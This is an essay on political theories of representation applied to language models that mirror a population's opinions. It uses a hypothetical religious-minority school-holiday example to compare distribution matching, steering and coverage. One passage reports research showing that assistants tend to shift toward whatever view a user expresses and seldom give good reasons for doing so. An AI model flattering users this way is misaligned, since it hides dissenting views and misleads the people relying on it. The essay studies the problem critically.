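Suppose a survey asked the religious minority about everything that concerns its members, and a model matched their answers exactly. The model would closely resemble the minority, but whether it would represent them depends on what representation involves. Political theorists have several accounts of that.

### Resembling a group and acting for it

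The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes four views of representation that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished in 1967. They lead to different ways of judging a representative:

| View | What it concerns | How to judge a representative |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | How someone gets the position, and whether people can hold them to account | Only by whether they hold the position legitimately and answer to those people |
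| Descriptive | How far someone resembles the people they represent | By how accurate the resemblance is |
| Symbolic | What someone stands for in those people's eyes | By whether the people accept them |
| Substantive | What someone does on those people's behalf | By whether the results serve their interests |

A model that matches a group's opinion distribution meets the descriptive standard for opinions, but it may still fail the other three. Pitkin thought that people should choose representatives for what they do, and that the descriptive view left "no room for representation as accountability". Her point also applies to an assistant. When a parent from the minority asks for help with a letter requesting a day off school, what matters is how persuasive the letter is, and a model with the majority's opinions might write a better one than a model that matches the minority's survey answers.

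*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (Fossen, 2019) separates two meanings of "represent". An elected politician represents voters by acting for them, while a picture represents its subject by portraying it. The alignment score measures how accurate a portrayal is. Someone who acts in other people's name normally needs their permission, but a portrayal can be accurate without it.

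Authorization is how people give someone the power to act for them. Accountability can mean that representatives have to explain their actions, or that people can punish a representative who acts badly, for instance by voting them out. A matched distribution provides neither. Survey respondents state their opinions without appointing anyone. A model can generate an explanation of its answer, but the religious minority can't dismiss the model or make the developer change it.

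Lazar and Manuali apply these ideas to projects that use language models in democratic politics. They list six values that democracy serves: authorization, equality, participation, reconciling competing interests, changing people's minds through discussion, and drawing on collective intelligence. They say that equality and authorization matter far more for the coercive power of the state than for a chatbot's conversational norms. The lack of authorization is therefore a decisive objection to some uses of a model and a minor one to others.

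### Opinions, interests and perspectives

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Iris Marion Young held that a representative can represent people's opinions, interests or perspectives. Opinions are their values, principles and priorities. Interests are whatever determines their prospects in life, such as material resources. Perspectives are social meanings, which appear in the questions people ask during public debate.

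In the school-holiday example, "schools should close" is an opinion. The minority's children, including those of the 5% who answer "no", have an interest in getting through school without bullying. Someone who asks why the school calendar already fits one religion contributes a perspective.

A matched distribution captures opinions, but only on the questions the survey asked. It can't capture interests, because people may be wrong about how a policy would affect them. It is even worse at capturing perspectives, since respondents can't ask the pollster questions. Coverage does somewhat better because the reasons in a response can describe an interest or challenge the question. Wu and Bodhwani warn that matching how often people give each answer doesn't show that a model has recovered their reasons, so a developer who claims to represent reasons has to test for them separately.

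### When a member's presence matters

Resemblance may still be worth something, even if it is not enough. The political theorist Anne Phillips gives four arguments for electing members of historically excluded groups: they serve as role models, their presence partly compensates for past injustice and betrayal, they put overlooked interests on the agenda, and they increase participation and strengthen the legitimacy of democratic institutions.

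Three of these arguments depend on a person holding the office, so a language model can't satisfy them. A model might help with overlooked interests by mentioning a concern that nobody has raised. But Phillips's argument relies on people whose experience lets them notice what a debate has left out, whereas a matched model reproduces answers to questions already on the agenda.

Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, argues that representatives from a group are most valuable where its members distrust outsiders, where they have not yet worked out what they want on an issue (their interests are "uncrystallized"), and where a history of subordination has made people doubt that members of the group can govern or that the government is legitimate.

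Uncrystallized interests are a serious problem for distribution matching. Suppose the government proposes a new attendance system that flags pupils with repeated absences. Most members of the minority haven't realized that absences for religious holidays would trigger the flag. A survey taken that week would record guesses and "don't knows", and a model that matched it would reproduce them. A representative from the minority might see the problem at once and explain it to the others, who would then change their answers. Lazar and Manuali make a similar objection to models that stand in for voters. These models extrapolate from people's earlier answers and give them no chance to change their minds by talking to people who disagree.

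Mansbridge (2023), in *Contingent Yes Revisited*, adds that the effort people put into this kind of representation should vary with the need for it. A marginalized community facing a new threat loses much more when outsiders report its opinions than a group that trusts the institutions around it and has settled opinions on the issue.

### Speaking for others

A model that describes a group's views to outsiders also raises the philosophical problem of speaking for others. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether this is ever valid, especially when those spoken for are unlike the speaker or less privileged. She is writing about academics, whose position gives authority to their claims about other people. An assistant that millions of people consult could acquire similar authority.

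Someone can come to represent a group without anyone intending it. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others treat as a group's spokesperson although neither they nor the group accept the role, sometimes despite their repeated protests. According to the philosopher Wendy Salkin, an audience can make someone an informal representative just by treating their statements as the group's, or by relying on them to find out what the group wants.

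If her account extends to software, a model becomes a spokesperson when the head teacher asks it what the minority thinks and trusts the answer without calling any of the families. The minority then has a representative that it didn't choose and may not know about. A disclaimer would help only if the head teacher acted on it. The harm is greater when the answer is wrong, and Wang and colleagues found that models' imitations of some groups resembled outsiders' guesses about them. They compare such imitation to research in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind participants.

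There are also sometimes good reasons to let outsiders speak for a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five that Salkin gives, including that speaking would unfairly burden members or expose them to serious harm. Both can apply to the religious minority. A family might be glad not to explain its religion to every new teacher, and a family that hides its religion can't explain it at all. A model that accurately reported the minority's opinions would help both families.

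### Questions about the minority

In some surveys, the whole population answers questions about one small group. Suppose the question is whether members of the religious minority face discrimination when they apply for jobs. If 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority answer "yes", the share for the whole population is 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.20 = 21.8%. A model that matches the population outputs "no" 78% of the time. Its "yes" answers also mostly reflect the majority's opinions, because the majority gives 89% of the population's "yes" answers (0.194 / 0.218).

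Population weights count everyone equally, but some people know more than others about hiring discrimination. Most people in the majority have never applied for a job as a member of the minority. Matching the minority's opinion distribution would be an improvement, though applicants often don't learn why an employer rejected them. An experiment that sent employers identical applications under different names would be better evidence than either group's opinion, and an assistant should cite such experiments where they exist.

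Members of a minority have a stronger claim to decide what others should call them, or to say which holidays they observe. An assistant answering such questions should use the group's opinion distribution instead of the population's, even if the person asking didn't ask for the group's view.

The school-holiday question concerns the minority's holidays, but closing the schools would also affect the majority's children and their parents' work. So the majority has a legitimate say in the policy, though it has no special knowledge of whether pupils who ask for days off get bullied. An assistant can rely on evidence and the minority's reports when describing what happens to those pupils, and present both groups' reasons when discussing what the schools should do.

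### Rare opinions that are false or hateful

In the school-holiday example, 1.5% of the population gives the bullying reason. Suppose another 1.5% wants the state to ban the minority's religion. A model that matches the population expresses both opinions equally often. If coverage counts every view that people hold, each opinion counts once. Any rule that protects minority opinions based only on how few people hold them must treat these two alike.

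Phillips and Mansbridge's arguments don't do this, because they concern groups that others have excluded or subordinated. They justify listening to people whose interests a debate has overlooked, but not giving an opinion special standing because it is unpopular. People who give the bullying reason describe a harm to themselves, ask for treatment that the majority already receives, and make a factual claim that researchers can test. The proposed ban would take away other people's freedom to practice their religion.

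An opinion isn't true or harmless just because members of a marginalized community hold it. If some members of a religious minority thought that schools should fire gay teachers, an accurate description of the minority would include their view, but an assistant advising a school on hiring should not follow it. Leaving that view out of the advice would not silence the minority, because other members, including gay members, disagree with it.

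False opinions need somewhat different treatment from hateful ones. If a rare belief about vaccines is false, an assistant can say that some people hold it and explain the evidence against it. Ignoring the belief would leave the people who hold it without an answer to their worry, and presenting it as one of several reasonable views would mislead everyone else.

These judgments are easy in extreme cases but difficult in many others. Sorensen and colleagues say that developers may want to stop users from steering a model towards hate speech, but they acknowledge that choosing which perspectives to allow can be subjective or arbitrary.

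### The case against letting developers choose

That acknowledgment gives supporters of matching their best argument. A published survey gives developers a target that they didn't write, and outsiders can check whether a model meets it. If developers may depart from it to exclude unreasonable views or amplify neglected ones, a few private companies decide whose opinions millions of people hear. Minorities have the most reason to worry about this, because a developer who is allowed to count the religious minority for more than 3% is also allowed to count it for less. A small guaranteed share could be safer for them than a larger one that depends on a company's goodwill.

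This argument is strong because it holds even if the survey is imperfect, as long as the survey is harder to manipulate than a developer's judgment. Lazar and Manuali give it some indirect support by arguing that people on the losing side need a procedure they can inspect, and that a language model's method of combining opinions is too opaque to satisfy them. People can at least inspect a fixed formula for weighting survey answers.

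But developers who match a survey still have to choose which population to match, and that choice can matter more than any later adjustment. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match. Suppose the hypothetical country has a neighbor of the same size where 90% of people belong to the minority's religion, and the two groups answer as they do in the first country. The neighbor's "yes" share is then 64%. For a model that serves both countries, neither the combined population nor the first country's is a neutral target. The model says "yes" about 38% of the time if it matches the combined population, compared with 11.8% if it matches the first country alone.

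Developers also needn't be the ones who authorize a departure. Evéquoz, Rochel and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections*, describe a primary election in the Swiss canton of Valais in which voters first decided what the result should look like. A citizens' movement was choosing 96 candidates from 151, and 1,905 people registered to vote. The first ballot asked them about three criteria:

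- **Gender:** equal numbers of men and women.
- **Age:** in each district, at least 10% of candidates aged 18 to 30, at least 10% over 65 and at least 40% in between.
- **Region:** places reserved for municipalities according to their population.

The organizers published the consequences of each criterion before the vote. In the second ballot, people voted for candidates, and a program then found the list with the most votes among all lists that met the approved criteria. The organizers could not choose among lists afterwards.

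A developer could borrow this procedure. The public might vote on a rule such as "on questions about a group's own experience, report what its members say", without knowing which groups or answers it would favor. This would answer much of the objection about unaccountable companies. It would not fully protect a 3% minority, because the other 97% could reject any rule that helped it. Someone would also still have to decide which rules go on the ballot. In Valais, the movement's board proposed the criteria after an internal consultation.

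### Describing opinion and deciding how to act on it

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A system that estimates public opinion should preserve the distribution it finds, while one built for deliberation or fairness may deliberately depart from it. They see no reason for these systems to share one ideal set of answers. When a developer combines aims, they recommend reporting how the change benefited the people it was meant to help and how much it reduced coverage or accuracy.

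Their distinction partly resolves the dispute over harmful opinions. A model that estimates opinion should include the 1.5% who want to ban the minority's religion, because the minority has good reason to want to know that number, but an assistant that gives advice does not have to recommend a ban 1.5% of the time.

It also weakens the claim that matching is neutral. "About 49% of people think schools should stay open on these holidays" describes public opinion, but "Schools should stay open on these holidays" recommends a policy, even if the model gives that answer to exactly 49% of users. Each of those users sees only the recommendation, not the distribution. A developer who makes an assistant answer in proportion to public opinion has therefore decided how to act on that opinion, and has to defend that decision like any other.

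The right decision depends on what people will do with the answer, so the distinction doesn't settle it. The table compares the three targets in five uses from the religious minority's point of view, assuming that a model achieves each target perfectly.

| Use | Distribution matching | Steering | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a poll | Learns how much support it has nationally | Learns how its own members would answer | Learns which views exist, but not how common they are |
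| An unprompted answer on a contested issue | Most people never hear its view | Only people who ask for its view hear it | Its reasons reach everyone, unless the developer excludes them as too rare |
| A request for the group's view | Outsiders' opinions replace its own | Its opinions reach the person asking, but the model may replace its spokespeople | Its internal disagreements are visible, but not their size |
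| A briefing for deliberation | Its reasons get very little space | Its views appear if the organizers think to ask for them | Its reasons get a hearing, but may seem more popular than they are |
| A decision binding everyone | Has a small chance of getting its way | Others count predictions in place of its votes | Others hear its reasons, but it has no vote |

### Forecasting a poll

Matching is the right target for forecasting, provided that the forecaster also checks the results for each group. A small group can decide a close vote. Suppose a referendum asks only whether schools should excuse pupils on request, and people who want schools to close vote in favor because that is the nearest option. The proposal passes with 51.35% (0.118 + 0.3955). A model that leaves out the minority and copies the majority forecasts an exact tie, although its distance from the population's distribution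 is only 0.018. That error could hurt the minority, whose members might accept a worse compromise if they believed the vote was a toss-up.

### An unprompted answer on a contested issue

Someone who asks an assistant whether schools should close on the minority's holidays will usually read only one answer. Coverage serves the minority best here because that answer then includes the minority's reasons, no matter who asks.

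Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that assistants tend to agree with whatever view a user expresses. This tendency shows why the pooled answers reveal so little about what each person reads. Suppose a model always agrees, and everyone in the country states their opinion before asking. The pooled answers then exactly match the opinions of the population and of each group within it. A test of matching would count this as a perfect result, but no one, in the minority or outside it, ever hears a view that differs from their own, so the head teacher never learns about the bullying.

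Vishwarupe and colleagues want an assistant to say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts between values, and change its position in response to reasons, not pressure. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring depends on someone's judgement of which changes are principled. A minority could reasonably object if only outsiders made that judgement. The test covers only two models, but its result fits Mundada and colleagues' finding that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief.

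When a short answer can't include every view, it makes sense to keep the reasons of the people whom a decision would affect most and to combine similar arguments from everyone else. This departs from counting people equally, so the developer should say that the assistant does it.

### A request for a group's view

Steering is the only one of the three targets that fits when someone asks what the minority thinks. The best answer reports shares in the third person and gives a source, for instance that 70% of 300 members in a recent survey wanted schools to close and 25% preferred excusing pupils. It should also give the main reasons on each side and direct the reader to organizations that members run. The minority's views then reach people who might never have met a member.

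A first-person answer that begins "As a member of this religion, I believe" is worse in almost every way. It can give only one opinion at a time, it encourages the model to invent a personality, and it makes the model sound like a spokesperson. A report reduces that last risk but can't eliminate it. The head teacher may still think she has consulted the minority, and its members would then lose a chance to speak to her themselves. If no good survey exists, the assistant should say so rather than guess.

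### A briefing for deliberation

A citizens' assembly or school board that is about to debate an issue needs to know the reasons on every side, so coverage is again the best target. Its briefing can give more space to reasons that members are unlikely to have heard, as long as it includes how many people hold each view.

When a model summarizes what the public has said, the greatest danger to a minority is that the model leaves out the minority's reasons. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that models tend to capture the most frequent points in a set of texts and miss rare but important ones. In a public consultation, a model could miss the few people who warn that a policy will seriously harm them. Human summarizers make mistakes too, but Lazar and Manuali point out that different people's biases may partly cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake in every consultation. The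 models they discuss date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

An organizer can test whether a model's summaries include rare but serious concerns. If 15 of 1,000 letters about school holidays mention bullying, the summary should mention it too. Before using a model, the organizer could take the letters from an old consultation, add a few that raise an unusual but serious objection, and check whether the summary includes it. Repeating the test with several objections, some from small groups, would show how often the model leaves one out.

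Even a perfect briefing gives the minority only part of what its members would get by attending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Suzanne Dovi divides political presence into attendance, voice and voting. A briefing provides some voice, but it can't answer a follow-up question from experience, object when the discussion goes wrong, or vote. If organizers use the briefing as a reason not to invite anyone from the minority, the minority could end up worse off than with no briefing. Models could also make attendance easier. Lazar and Manuali suggest using them to translate or simplify information for citizens who struggle with the national language.

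### A decision binding everyone

None of the three targets is suitable for making decisions that everyone must obey. Lazar and Manuali argue that people with conflicting interests need a procedure that is fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. They think language models don't meet this standard, but majority voting does when combined with constitutional limits that protect basic rights and persistent minorities.

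Under majority rule a group of 3% can lose every vote, so a minority might prefer decisions drawn at random from the population's opinions. If a matched model made the draw, schools would close on the minority's holidays with a probability of 11.8%. Drawing one ballot at random in public would give the minority the same chance, and everyone could watch the draw. The model would have no advantage over this, and people would have to wonder whether someone had tampered with it.

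Some researchers propose that models predict how each citizen would vote and cast the votes for them. Suppose a model did this in the school-holiday referendum and gave every citizen the most common answer in their group. It would cast all of the majority's votes against excusing pupils and all of the minority's votes for it, so a proposal that would have passed with 51% would get 3%. Better predictions would reduce the error, but citizens would still not have authorized the result by voting, and the losers would have no simple way to check it.

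Lazar and Manuali think that watching a majority vote take place gives the losing side a strong reason to accept the result, but that this reason isn't decisive, especially for people in a persistent minority. A group that expects to lose almost every vote needs rights that a court will enforce and representatives it can replace. An accurate model could help the group's members find out what their rights are and write to their representatives.
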